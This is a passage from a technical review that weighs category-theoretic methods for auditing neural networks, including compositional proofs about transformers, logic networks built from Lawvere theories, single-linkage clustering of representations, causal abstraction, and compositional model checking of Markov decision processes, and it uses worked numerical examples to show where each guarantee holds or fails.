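The proof also has a gap in its account of attention. In an attention layer, each position computes a weighted average over all positions. Queries and keys determine the weights, and the value matrix determines what each position contributes. Sargsyan argues that different spellings give different keys, which give different weights and therefore different outputs. But different weights can give the same output. If two positions both contribute the value 5, the average is 5 whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.8.

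Setting the value matrix to zero stops each position from taking anything from the others, but its own letter still passes through the rest of the network. If the network also ignores position and turns each letter into 32 points, listed in order, it does exactly what the compiled decoder does. So a transformer with the right weights can respect joining and draw useful paths, but nothing guarantees that training will find such weights or stay near them.

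An appendix to Sargsyan's paper has a more careful version. It leaves out equivalent words and claims only that attention mixes segments for "generic" weights, meaning all but an exceptional set. It also acknowledges that a transformer can learn to compose approximately, and that on longer words the quality may fall "smoothly, abruptly, or not at all". These statements are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that "attention-based architectures cannot learn this structure".

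The two-circles task never requires working out the combined effect of all the letters so far. The third stretch of the path, for example, depends only on the third letter, and the compiled decoder draws it without using the first two. The task therefore avoids another obstacle Sargsyan suggests, that working out the combined effect may need more layers than a fixed transformer has.

Better-controlled experiments show when transformers have trouble composing functions. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a six-letter string. In one test, each function replaced letters according to a fixed random table, and no two sequences had the same overall effect. Transformers trained only on final answers got every unseen sequence wrong, even sequences of two functions. Transformers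 trained to write out each intermediate string were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the training length, but became unreliable as the length moved away from it.

Pruthi and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Different sequences of functions such as "sort" and "keep only the vowels" often do the same thing, much like equivalent words on the torus, so a transformer trained on one sequence can answer for an equivalent one without composing anything. Accuracy on unseen sequences was 70% when all of them had equivalents in the training set and 4% when none did.

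Writing out the intermediate strings moves the composition from inside the network to a procedure around it. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) take this further in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, with a program that keeps a long text outside the language model, calls the model on short pieces and combines the answers. They trained on short tasks and tested on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The program's scores on the long tasks stayed close to its training scores, while those of the model working alone did not. Like Sargsyan's decoder, the program composes with ordinary code. It uses no category theory, and it has no correctness theorem because any single call to the model can be wrong.

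### Logic as a category of formulas

Nye first represents a set of logical laws as a Lawvere theory, a category whose objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The object n is the product of n copies of 1. A map from n to 1 is a formula in n variables, and composition is substitution. Formulas that are equal under the laws are the same map. In Boolean logic, for example, "x and y" and "y and x" are one map, and there are 16 maps from 2 to 1, one for each truth table on two bits.

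A model of the theory is a functor that preserves products. It assigns a set A to the object 1, and it assigns to each formula in n variables a function from n elements of A to one. Because equal formulas are the same map, the functor must give them the same function. The ordinary truth tables are the model in which A = {0, 1}. (Each Lawvere theory also determines a monad, and the theory's models are that monad's algebras.)

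A network needs a model made of smooth functions on real numbers, so that gradient descent can train it. Nye assigns a differentiable layer to each connective and wires the layers together in the shape of the formula. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the layers are:

- x and y: σ(β(x + y − 1.5))
- x or y: σ(β(x + y − 0.5))
- not x: σ(β(1 − 2x))

Some laws hold exactly, such as the commutativity of "and", because swapping x and y leaves x + y unchanged for every input and every β. Others fail, such as "x and x equals x". At β = 10, this law nearly holds when x is 1, where the result is the 0.993 mentioned earlier. But if x is 0.7, then "x and x" is σ(−1), or about 0.27, and raising β moves the result even closer to 0. In the limit, every x below 0.75 goes to 0 and every x above it goes to 1, so the law holds only at 0 and 1.

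Nye's example is the distributive law, under which "x and (y or z)" should equal "(x and y) or (x and z)" for all inputs. With β = 10 and all three inputs true, the left side is 0.9933 and the right side is 0.9999997. The difference is small, but it occurs even with Boolean inputs.

Better formulas wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose "not" is any continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Its graph must cross the diagonal, so some value p satisfies not-p = p. Boolean logic requires "p and not-p" to be false. Here that is "p and p", which is p, so p is false. It also requires "p or not-p" to be true, and the same reasoning makes p true. True and false would then be the same value. No continuous operations on [0, 1] can obey all the Boolean laws, whatever their weights. (The same holds on the whole real line, because a continuous function that undoes itself must also have a fixed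 point there.)

This also undermines the gradient descent method described earlier, which must stay on the surface of weights that satisfy all the laws. That surface is empty for Boolean logic if the laws must hold exactly on all inputs, so training has no valid starting point. Nye misses this problem when proving that every Lawvere theory gives a functor into parametrised maps, because the proof covers identities and composites but not whether equal formulas receive equal functions.

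So the claim in Nye's abstract that logical violations are impossible is false for this construction. The body claims only that the networks approach perfect consistency on Boolean inputs as β grows, which is correct. Nye reports no experiments and leaves practical training to future work.

### A guarantee that does hold

The gates are more reliable on near-Boolean inputs than Nye's general error bound suggests. For formulas ten layers deep at β = 10, that bound is about 2,000 times an unspecified constant, which makes it almost uninformative for values between 0 and 1. A direct calculation gives a more useful bound when every input to a gate is within 0.008 of 0 or 1. The error is largest for "and" with two true inputs and "or" with two false ones, where the output is still within σ(−4.84), or about 0.0079, of the right answer. Each output is therefore accurate enough to feed into another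 gate, and the error stays below 0.008 in a formula of any depth.

An auditor could check this in a few lines without a Lawvere theory. Electronic engineers use the same idea when they design digital circuits so that each gate corrects small voltage errors. But because the gates are fixed, the circuit has nothing to learn, and the learning has to happen in the network that supplies its inputs. A network that recognises objects in images will often return values such as 0.7, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

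### Constraints without category theory

Other researchers get guarantees by construction from ordinary algebra. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses HardNet, which adds a final layer that moves any forbidden output to a permitted one. Suppose two motors may draw at most 1 kilowatt between them, and the network outputs 0.8 and 0.6. The total is 0.4 too high, so the layer subtracts 0.2 from each and returns 0.6 and 0.4. The constraints hold for all weights, provided that they are linearly independent and some output satisfies all of them.

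*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows any number of linear constraints, which may change with the input, and trains the correcting layer along with the rest of the network. *Casper* (2026) aims to provide a similar guarantee for logical constraints on outputs that fall into categories, with no problem-specific engineering beyond writing down the constraints. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) lists several older related methods, each limited to a particular class of constraints.

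A correcting layer is more practical than Nye's construction for a rule such as "never report both a red and a green light", because it enforces the rule on the output itself and the rest of the network can still learn. Sargsyan's rule for joining is harder to enforce this way because it relates the outputs for three inputs (two words and their combination), and a correcting layer processes only one input at a time. Building the output from separate pieces makes the rule easy to enforce, although the essential step is a program that appends lists.

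### Somebody has to know the laws

Sargsyan needs the generators and relations of the space before building the network, and Nye needs the axioms of the logic. A wrong law is worse than a missing one, because no amount of data can correct it. Nye presents it as an advantage that a network built for Boolean logic can't learn to violate commutativity. But if an engineer used Nye's "and" to join the steps of a recipe, the network could never learn that "chop the onions and fry them" means something different from "fry the onions and chop them".

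Sargsyan suggests robot route planning as an application, because routes around two obstacles have the same structure as journeys around the two circles. A word specifies how the route winds around each obstacle. A route can match the specified winding and still hit a third obstacle that nobody listed.

Even when the laws are right, a network can satisfy them while mapping its inputs to the wrong symbols. Suppose it reads two handwritten bits and is trained only on labels for whether they differ. If it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the logical part of the system still computes every label correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

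In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) study shortcuts with the same branch of type theory that Sargsyan uses. They average the network's probabilities over the group of all reversible relabellings of the concepts that leave the labels unchanged. In the example, if the network gives the bits (0, 1) a probability of 0.9 and (1, 0) a probability of 0.1, averaging makes both 0.5, while the answer "the bits differ" keeps its probability of 1. On shortcut tests with handwritten digits, the averaged probabilities matched the true frequencies better than those of an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, and accuracy on the labels didn't change.

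Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also proved their main counting theorem in Lean. The proof uses only standard facts about finite groups, so type theory was more an inspiration for the method than a requirement. The averaging doesn't identify the correct reading, and it is exact only when the data have the symmetry. But the relabellings depend only on the laws, so an auditor can compute them before training and find which concepts the labels cannot determine.

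## Universal properties of learned representations

The relabellings in the last section come from the task, not from any particular network. A network's representations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each input, depend on what it has learned. An auditor might be able to use a universal property of these representations to work out what the network has learned. The strongest result of this kind is about clustering, a common way to examine representations. It shows that only one clustering method satisfies a small set of conditions.

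### One clustering method survives

Hierarchical clustering groups similar data points at every scale. Each point starts in its own group, and groups merge as a distance threshold r rises. Single linkage measures the distance between two groups by their closest pair of points, complete linkage by their furthest pair, and average linkage by the mean distance over all pairs.

Suppose two inputs have representations at 0 and 2 on a line. All three methods merge them at r = 2. An auditor then adds an input whose representation is at 3. The points at 2 and 3 merge first, at r = 1. Under complete linkage, the point at 0 is 3 away from that group, so it joins only at r = 3. Adding the new point has therefore split the original pair at r = 2.5, where they were previously together. Average linkage has the same fault for r between 2 and 2.5. Under single linkage, the point at 0 is still 2 away from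 the group, so the original pair still merges at r = 2.

Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, impose three conditions:

- Two points on their own, at distance δ, merge at exactly r = δ.
- If a map from one data set to another never increases a distance, then any two points that share a cluster at threshold r have images that share a cluster at r.
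- No points merge while r is below the smallest distance in the data.

The second condition is functoriality. Adding a point is one of the maps it covers, so complete and average linkage both fail this condition. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that single linkage is the only method that meets all three conditions. They published a first version of this result in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* (2008), in reply to Kleinberg's 2002 impossibility theorem. Kleinberg showed that no method returning a single partition can at once ignore the units of distance, produce every possible partition, and return the same partition when clusters become tighter and further apart.

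The proof is short. If two points are at most r apart, a two-point data set with distance r can be mapped onto them without increasing any distance. The two points must therefore share a cluster at r, and so must any points joined by a chain of such hops. This shows that the method makes every merge single linkage makes. It makes no others, because shrinking each single-linkage cluster at r to a point leaves points that are all more than r apart, so none of them merge at r. If the method had merged two points from different clusters, their images would also have to merge by functoriality, which is a contradiction.

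Single linkage also has a universal property in the strict sense. Let u(x, y) be the threshold at which x and y merge, which is the smallest r for which a chain of data points connects x to y with consecutive points at most r apart. Then u is an ultrametric, meaning that it satisfies u(x, z) ≤ max(u(x, y), u(y, z)). It is the largest ultrametric that never exceeds the original distance. So if a map from the data to an ultrametric space doesn't increase the original distances, it doesn't increase u either.

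The method is also stable. If every distance in a data set changes by at most η, every merge threshold changes by at most η. Carlsson and Mémoli extend this to data sets of different sizes using the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how closely two spaces can be matched. Under this distance, the outputs are never further apart than the inputs. Complete linkage has no such bound. With points at 0, 1 and 2, and ties merged together, everything joins at r = 1. Moving the last point to 2.01 delays its merge from r = 1 to r = 2.01.

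An auditor who clusters a network's representations with single linkage therefore knows that testing more inputs will never split a cluster found at a given threshold. The 2008 paper suggests using this for data sets too large to cluster whole. Each cluster in a sample lies inside exactly one cluster of the union of two samples, so an auditor can trace which clusters persist from sample to sample. This guarantee is about the analysis and holds for any network weights. It doesn't show whether a cluster corresponds to a concept, or whether the network uses the distinction between clusters.

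### The price of uniqueness

Single linkage can't distinguish a compact cluster from a long chain of points. A hundred points spaced 1 apart on a line merge at r = 1, although the ends are 99 apart, and so do a hundred points that are all 1 from one another. *Cotorsion torsion triples and the representation theory of filtered hierarchical clustering* (2019) gives this chaining effect as the reason practitioners prefer other methods, since single linkage can fail to separate two dense regions joined by a sparse one. If a network represents harmful and harmless requests in two dense regions, a sparse chain of borderline requests between them is enough to merge them.

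The functoriality condition causes this because it requires a method to respect maps that merge many points into one, so the method can't take account of how many points there were. In *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (2010), Carlsson and Mémoli allow only maps that send different points to different points, and many more methods then qualify. One joins two neighbours only if they belong to a trio whose members are all within r of one another. A line of points spaced r apart contains no such trio, so this method doesn't chain them together, and adding points still never splits a cluster. If only maps that preserve every distance are allowed, almost any method qualifies. So the uniqueness depends on which changes to the data the auditor decides should not matter.

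Clustering methods that avoid chaining tend to be unstable. Under the trio rule, the points 0 and 1 never merge, because there are only two of them. If a third point is added at 1.001, all three merge at distance 1.001. The new point nearly duplicates the point at 1, so the input barely changes in Gromov–Hausdorff distance, but the output changes a lot. *Gromov-Hausdorff stability of linkage-based hierarchical clustering methods* (2013) proves that, apart from exotic cases, adding any condition against chaining makes a linkage method unstable.

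Network representations also have no natural unit of distance, because one layer can double all its outputs and the next can halve them without changing what the network does. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that if a functorial clustering method allows maps that shrink distances, returns a single partition, and gives the same result when all distances are rescaled, it must either always keep every point separate or always put all points in one cluster. An auditor therefore has to choose a distance threshold for each layer or keep the whole hierarchy of clusters.

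### Pictures of representations

Researchers often plot representations in two dimensions with a manifold learning algorithm, which places points so that distances in the plot reflect those in the data. *Functorial Manifold Learning* (Shiebler, 2020) shows that any such algorithm whose result doesn't depend on the order of the points can be split into a hierarchical clustering and a rule that turns the clusters into a loss to minimise. It then classifies algorithms by the changes to the data they respect. Adding points changes the loss of IsoMap, an older algorithm, predictably, but "will completely disrupt" the loss of UMAP, which rescales distances according to local density. A UMAP plot of a network's representations may therefore change when someone adds test inputs, even though the network is the same.

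Shiebler also bounds the effect of noise. Suppose noise changes each distance by at most ε, and each relevant term of the loss is at most K/2 in size. For algorithms such as IsoMap, the layout learned from the noisy data then has a loss on the clean data at most Kn²(1 − e^(−ε)) above the minimum, where n is the number of points. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.01K per pair.

The bound applies to the loss, but people look at the picture. Suppose three points are all 1 apart and we place them on a line to minimise the squared errors in distance. The best layout puts neighbours ⅔ apart, and any of the three points can go in the middle with exactly the same loss. The slightest noise can determine which one does, so a point can move by ⅔ while the loss stays well within the bound.

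Splitting algorithms this way also suggests new ones. Shiebler combined the loss of multidimensional scaling, a standard method, with single linkage and tested the result on simulated DNA. The task was to match a repeatedly mutated sequence to its original, given the intermediate mutations. With 100 originals, ten sequences in each list of successive mutations and a two-dimensional layout, accuracy rose from 21% to 61%. With five dimensions, it rose from 74% to 93%. The weakness of single linkage is an advantage here because each list is a chain, so the result doesn't suggest the new algorithm would be better for data in general.

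### Knowing an object by its relations

*On the Power of Foundation Models* (Yuan, 2022) aims to describe learned representations themselves, whereas the clustering theorem describes a tool for examining them. A foundation model is a large model trained on one broad "pretext" task, such as predicting the next word, and then applied to other tasks. Yuan treats the relationships that the model learns from the pretext task as the maps of a category, and relies on the Yoneda lemma.

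According to the Yoneda lemma, the maps into an object from every object, together with how those maps compose, determine it up to isomorphism. For example, take the positive whole numbers as objects, with one map from n to m whenever n divides m. If the only divisors of a number are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, the number must be 12. The full statement is more general. For any functor F from a category to sets, and any object c, the natural transformations from "maps out of c" to F correspond one to one with the elements of F(c). Reversing all the arrows gives the version about maps into an object. *Topos Theory for Generative AI and LLMs* (2025) also uses the full statement as a basis for describing generative models.

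Yuan's theorem on prompting is that a model can solve a task with a prompt if and only if the task is representable. A task is representable if there is an object P such that the correct answer for every input X is the set of maps from X to P, and P is then the prompt. For example, if a map from n to m means that n divides m, the task "does n divide 12?" is representable, with P = 12. The task "does n divide 12 or 18?" is not, because 12 and 18 would both have to divide P, so 36 would also divide P, but 36 divides neither 12 nor 18.

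Fine-tuning, in Yuan's sense, trains a small extra network on top of the frozen model. Yuan proves that, with fine-tuning, a model with the minimum power its pretext task requires can potentially solve any task defined on the category, given enough data and other resources. This is because, by the Yoneda lemma, a representation that records all of an object's relations identifies the object up to isomorphism, so a large enough extra network can use it to look up the answer. For "12 or 18", the extra network only has to combine two answers.

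The phrase "up to isomorphism" limits which tasks the theorem covers. Suppose the pretext task is to recognise rotations, so that the objects are images and the maps are rotations. A half turn makes a 6 into a 9, so the two images are isomorphic, and a functor into a set of separate labels must give them the same label. Reading digits requires different labels for them, so it isn't a functor on this category and the theorem doesn't cover it.

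Yuan also proves that, given how texts relate to one another and how they correspond to images, a model can represent an unseen image from the relations of the matching text. Yuan uses this to explain how a model can represent a chair shaped like an avocado. The argument requires the relations among images to match those among texts, but real captions leave out a lot. For example, two very different photographs can both have the caption "a red ball".

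### Do the theorems predict anything about a trained model?

The theorems assume unlimited data and computing power, an infinitely large model, perfect training and no error on the pretext task. Yuan chose these assumptions to isolate limits that come from the structure of a task, but they leave out nearly everything an auditor would want to know about a particular network.

A finite model captures only some of an object's relations. For example, knowing which of the numbers 1 to 5 divide an unknown number isn't enough to distinguish 12 from 24, because both are divisible by 1, 2, 3 and 4 but not 5. The Yoneda lemma doesn't guarantee that a partial set of relations identifies an object, and it doesn't indicate which relations would be enough.

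Yuan's theorems also give no bound for models that are nearly perfect. Suppose 1% of a model's training text is about drug doses, and the model predicts everything else perfectly but guesses at doses. Its error on the pretext task is at most 1%, yet it is useless to a hospital that only needs it to predict doses. To help an auditor, a theorem would have to bound the error on the new task in terms of the error on the pretext task.

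A different problem with the prompting theorem is that it does little more than connect two definitions. A prompt P solves a task if the maps from X to P give the right answer for every X, and a task being representable means nearly the same thing. The theorem's predictions therefore depend entirely on the choice of category. If the category also contains the phrase "a divisor of 12 or 18" as an object, with a map from each number it describes, the task that had no prompt now has one. Real language models accept compound instructions like this, and nobody has written down the category for a real model in enough detail to test which tasks are representable.

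Yuan's most concrete corollary is that training on rotations alone doesn't guarantee that prompting can solve image classification. No rotation turns one cat into a different cat, so no single image has maps from all the cats and only the cats. This is correct for the category, but a trained network may learn to detect heads and legs because they show which way is up, and those features can help it recognise cats. The corollary therefore can't predict that the network will fail. Yuan argues that the limits probably carry over to practice, but also says that the framework won't produce better supervised learning algorithms, and treats the loss and the optimiser as implementation details. The theorems are more useful for choosing a pretext task. If the task's relations don't distinguish two things that matter, an engineer has a reason to add another task.

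### When a simple description is faithful

A more direct approach is to propose a simple description of what a network computes and check that description. Tull, Lorenz, Clark, Khan and Coecke give a general framework for this in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024). They describe a model as a string diagram with a concrete function for each box, and an interpretation gives the boxes and wires meanings that people understand.

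Some explanations come from the diagram alone. If no path of wires leads from an applicant's postcode to a loan decision, the postcode entered can't influence the decision, whatever the weights are. The framework works well for linear models, decision rules and causal models, whose parts have meanings from the start. In an ordinary network, nearly every input has a path to every output, and training doesn't give the boxes meanings. Tull and colleagues leave open how to train models with meaningful structure in practice.

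Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a simpler model matches a network whose parts have no labels. A translation, τ, maps the network's hidden values to the simple model's variables. The simple model is faithful if running a step of the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then running the matching step of the simple model, even when someone sets a hidden value by hand.

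The condition has the form of a natural transformation. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (Otsuka and Saigo, 2022) defines a causal model as a functor from its diagram to probabilistic maps, and an abstraction as a natural transformation between two such functors. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) also treats causal models as functors. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) adds a functor that picks out the part of the detailed model corresponding to each piece of the simple one, and proves that, for probabilistic models, the result agrees exactly with a definition of causal abstraction stated without category theory.

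For example, suppose a network adds three numbers by computing a hidden value s = 2(a + b) and then returning s/2 + c. The simple description is "add a and b, then add c", and the translation halves s, so both steps match. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, s is 6 and the output is 6. If an auditor replaces s with 10, its value when a = 4 and b = 1, the output becomes 8. Making the corresponding change in the simple description, replacing a + b with 5, also gives 5 + 3 = 8.

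A second network computes b + c and then adds a. It also computes 2(a + b), but doesn't use that value to produce its output. The translation still recovers a + b correctly on every input, so the network would pass a test that only decodes hidden values. But replacing the value with 10 leaves the output at 6, so the description fails. Ordinary testing can't tell the two networks apart, because they return the same answer for every input.

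The categorical form makes the checking modular. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains that a natural transformation can be pulled through a whole diagram, one box at a time. If every box passes its own check exactly, every combination of boxes passes too.

### How errors add up

Real networks match a description only approximately, so the errors matter. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, consider simplifying a model and then simplifying the result. They argue that the total error should be at most the sum of the errors of the stages, and they construct a category of causal models where this is true. If the first simplification has an error of 0.02 and the second 0.03, the two together have an error of at most 0.05.

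Errors also build up across the steps of a single description, and how much they grow depends on how they are measured. Suppose each of ten steps has an error of 0.001. If the measure is the largest difference in the probability that two models give to any event, later steps can't magnify earlier errors, so the total is at most 0.01. If it is the ordinary distance between numbers, later steps can magnify earlier errors, as later layers can with small violations of equivariance. But when a network computes exact numbers, the probability measure assigns the maximum error to even a tiny difference, such as a hidden value of 5.001 instead of 5. An additive bound is therefore most useful when the simple model's variables are discrete, such as "the price is above the limit".

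### Finding the description

A definition of faithfulness lets an auditor test a proposed description, but it doesn't supply the description or the translation. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) addresses the problem of finding them, using category theory to formulate the problem and numerical optimisation to solve it. It tests its algorithms on synthetic data and brain data, not on the internals of a trained network.

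The best-known checks on language models come from research that doesn't use category theory. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two limits. They proposed a simple model with two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. They searched for a rotation of the hidden values that lined up with those variables, and tested it by copying hidden values from one run into another, as in the addition example. The simple model predicted the effects well. This is evidence about one small task and one set of weights, on the inputs they sampled.

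The search can also succeed too easily, because a flexible enough translation can do the computation itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be any nonlinear function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments, translations matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The match was 100% accurate, although the models couldn't do the task.

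This is a serious problem for the categorical definitions, because they require only that a suitable translation exists and don't limit how complicated it can be. An auditor has to add a limit, for example by allowing only rotations, as Wu and colleagues did. Any such limit assumes something about how networks store information. A random network can pass the test if the limit is too loose. If it is too strict, the test can reject a correct description because the network encodes its variables in a way the allowed translations can't decode.

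## Checking a whole system that contains a network

Causal abstraction tests a description of what happens inside a network, whereas researchers in categorical systems theory usually describe the machine that contains the network, along with its surroundings and requirements. They treat the network as one component that must meet a condition. If every component meets its condition, a theorem about how the components fit together should establish that the whole system is safe.

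### Joining open systems

Scientists often study systems in isolation from their surroundings, but Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, points out that many systems can't be isolated. A cell, for example, dies when removed from everything outside its walls. An open system has an interface, which consists of its inputs and outputs. Engineers build larger systems by joining interfaces.

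A Moore machine is a simple open system. It has a set of states, a function that gives the output for each state, and a function that takes the current state and an input and gives the next state. These two functions have the same shape as the get and put of a lens. Wiring the output of one Moore machine into the input of another gives a new Moore machine, whose states are pairs containing one state from each.

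Suppose a sorting machine sends parcels alternately to a left chute and a right chute and counts them. At each step, a cleaning arm moves to the chute the sorter has just used and logs the move. The arm must never be at the chute where the next parcel will go. The joined system has infinitely many states because the count and the log keep growing.

An auditor can replace the sorter with a simpler one that stores only which chute comes next, and the arm with one that stores only its position. The simplified system has four states. If it starts with the left chute next and the arm on the right, it moves to "right next, arm left" and then back, so it never reaches the two dangerous states. This result also holds for the real system, because each simplification gives the same state whether the auditor simplifies before or after a step, and neither changes the signals that pass between the machines.

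Double categorical systems theory generalises this argument. A double category has objects and two kinds of map between them. Here the objects are interfaces, maps in one direction describe wiring, and maps in the other describe translations, such as the step from a detailed model to a simple one. A square with two sides of each kind means that a wiring and a translation are compatible. Squares can be joined in both directions, so an auditor gets the same result whether they simplify the parts and then wire them together, or wire them together and then simplify.

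*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) puts systems, their interactions and the maps between them into one framework of this kind, often called DOTS. The paper covers Moore machines in detail, as well as Petri nets, which describe tokens moving between places. With this framework, the argument about simplified parts needs proving only once for many types of system. Checking the sorter doesn't require a double category, though, and the argument requires each simplification to be exact. If the arm finds the right chute with a camera and a network that misreads one image in a thousand, the simple arm no longer describes it, and the auditor needs probabilities.

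### Two parts in a row

Suppose part A of a task succeeds with probability at least 0.99, and part B succeeds with probability at least 0.98 from every state in which A can hand over to it. The whole task then succeeds with probability at least 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702.

Suppose the 0.98 is an average over two entry states. Half of B's tests started in each state, and B succeeded every time from one and 96% of the time from the other. If A always leads to the harder state, the bound falls to 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.9504, and the permitted failure rate rises from 2.98% to 4.96%. Both measurements are accurate and the multiplication is right. The error is in the interface, which gives an average over entry states when the calculation needs a bound for each one.

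This mistake is easy to make with learned components, because test scores are averages. A network that is right on 98% of a test set may be less or more accurate inside the system, where the component before it may produce a different mix of inputs. If nobody knows how often A leads to each state, 0.9504 is the only figure an auditor can rely on.

The entry state must also include everything A leaves behind that affects B. If A can drain the battery but the entry state records only the robot's position, a bound "from every entry state" may not cover a robot that arrives with a flat battery.

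### What each component has to report

Model checkers are programs that calculate whether a model satisfies a specification. For systems that involve both chance and choice, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state a controller picks an action, and the action determines the probability of each possible next state. A rule for picking actions is called a scheduler.

Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, give each MDP entrances and exits so that they can join MDPs in string diagrams. Connecting the exits of one MDP to the entrances of another puts the two in sequence. When two MDPs are side by side, the system is in only one of them at a time, like a robot in one of two rooms. The diagrams can also contain loops.

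They wanted to calculate the best expected reward of a whole diagram from results for its parts. The rewards of the parts aren't enough. Suppose part A reaches its exit half the time and collects a reward of 4 when it does, so it contributes 2 on average. A different part, A′, always reaches its exit and collects 2. Both have an expected reward of 2. If the next part always finishes and adds 10, the sequence starting with A earns 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while the one starting with A′ earns 2 + 10 = 12. (Runs that never reach the final exit count as zero.)

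The remedy is to report the probability of reaching each exit as well as the reward. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the analysis is then a functor, so the solution of "A, then B" is the composite of the solutions of A and B. Category theory helped them find this remedy. They knew which operations the set of solutions had to support, and they looked for the smallest addition to the rewards that would support them. This is better evidence for the fifth premise than most of the examples so far, because without the theory a programmer would have had to guess what to add.

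Schedulers also complicate checking because the best choice in one component depends on what comes next. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two exits. One scheduler reaches them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and another with 0.6 and 0.2. If the rest of the system succeeds with probability 0.8 from the first exit and 0.3 from the second, the first scheduler succeeds overall with probability 0.37 and the second with 0.54. If the rest of the system instead succeeds with probability 0.2 from the first exit and 0.7 from the second, the first scheduler is better, with an overall probability of 0.53 compared with 0.26. The checker therefore has to keep every scheduler that might be best for a component, or analyse the rest of the system before choosing one.

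The second approach has a new problem to solve for the component each time its surroundings differ, but earlier results can bound the new answer. Suppose 0.54 is the best that any scheduler can do with the weights 0.8 and 0.3, and the next problem has the weights 0.75 and 0.3. The second scheduler still achieves 0.51, and no scheduler can beat 0.54 because neither weight has increased. The checker can therefore bound the answer to within 0.03 without solving the component again. The error bounds are sound whenever the program stops, but Watanabe and colleagues have not proved that it always stops.

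Other properties need different information from each component. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) covers whether a controller can make a system keep returning to a goal forever with probability one, as a patrol robot must keep returning to its charger. The sizes of the probabilities don't matter here. For each entrance, a component has to report which sets of exits a strategy can lead to without getting trapped, and whether it might visit the goal on the way. A component with ten exits has 1,024 possible sets of exits, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. A second algorithm, which runs in polynomial time, avoids the list by starting with a strategy that reaches as many entrances as possible, then removing the entrances from which losing is unavoidable.

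An interface adequate for one specification can be useless for another, so a certificate for a component should state which questions about the whole system it can help answer.

### Measured gains

The 2023 program, CompMDP, solved models with 100 million to a billion states in 6 to 130 seconds on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) describes a later program that calculates upper and lower bounds instead of exact answers. The table compares both programs with checkers that treat the model as a single piece. The first three rows are for CompMDP with its lower-level components left whole, and the rest are for the later program at its tighter setting.

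| Model | States | Single piece | By components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 batches of network packets | 250,000 | 56–65 s | 1–3 s |
| Patrol of a neighbourhood | 100 million | over 1,200 s | 22 s |
| Wholesale dispatch | 50 million | over 1,200 s | 14 s |
| Chain of 10 large rooms | 110,000 | 1 s | 22 s |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 22 s |
| One-way grid, 200 × 200 large rooms | 420 million | out of memory | 84 s |
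| Two-way grid, 100 × 100 small rooms | 850,000 | 19 s | over 900 s |

Most of the gain comes from repetition. The 2,000 rooms in the chain are copies of six designs, so the program solves six rooms, reuses the answers, and takes as long for 10 rooms as for 2,000. CompMDP shows the same effect. Disguising identical components in one patrol model, so that the program had to solve more of them separately, raised the time from 21 seconds to 42 and then to 83. A factory in which every machine had its own trained controller would benefit much less.

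Splitting a model too finely also slows checking. CompMDP timed out on the packet models when it broke them down to individual states, but took a few seconds when it treated each batch as one piece. The two-way grid fails because each room has up to four exits, which creates too many trade-offs between them.

Loops can also turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a robot enters a room and reaches its goal with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009. With probability 0.99 it goes back to the previous room, which always sends it forward again. If it does neither, it fails. Its chance of eventually reaching the goal is then between 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 and 0.009/(1 − 0.99) = 0.9, so an uncertainty of 0.008 about one room becomes an uncertainty of 0.8 about the whole system. In the experiments the error usually shrank, because the program had already found a nearly optimal scheduler. But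 on the largest one-way grid of dice games, the looser setting gave limits that were 1 apart, which provides no information about a probability. The tighter setting took 88 seconds instead of 46 and reduced the gap to 0.0007.

The later program also weakens the case for category theory. Category theory helped Watanabe and colleagues find the first algorithm, but they note that every definition, result and proof in the Pareto-curve paper stands on its own "without any use of category theory".

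### When a component learns

None of these benchmarks contains a neural network. Their components are tables of probabilities. To apply the method to a network, someone would first have to derive such a table from it.

If a network picks the actions in an MDP, it is a scheduler. Model checkers can calculate the highest probability of reaching an error state under any scheduler, and this bound holds for all weights and needs no table. It is often too weak to help. For example, a bad enough controller could steer any car into a wall, so the bound is 1. Once the trained weights are fixed, the MDP has no choices left and the bound can be much lower. After retraining, an auditor has to recheck the component that changed, but the rest of the calculation stands if that component still meets the limits in its interface.

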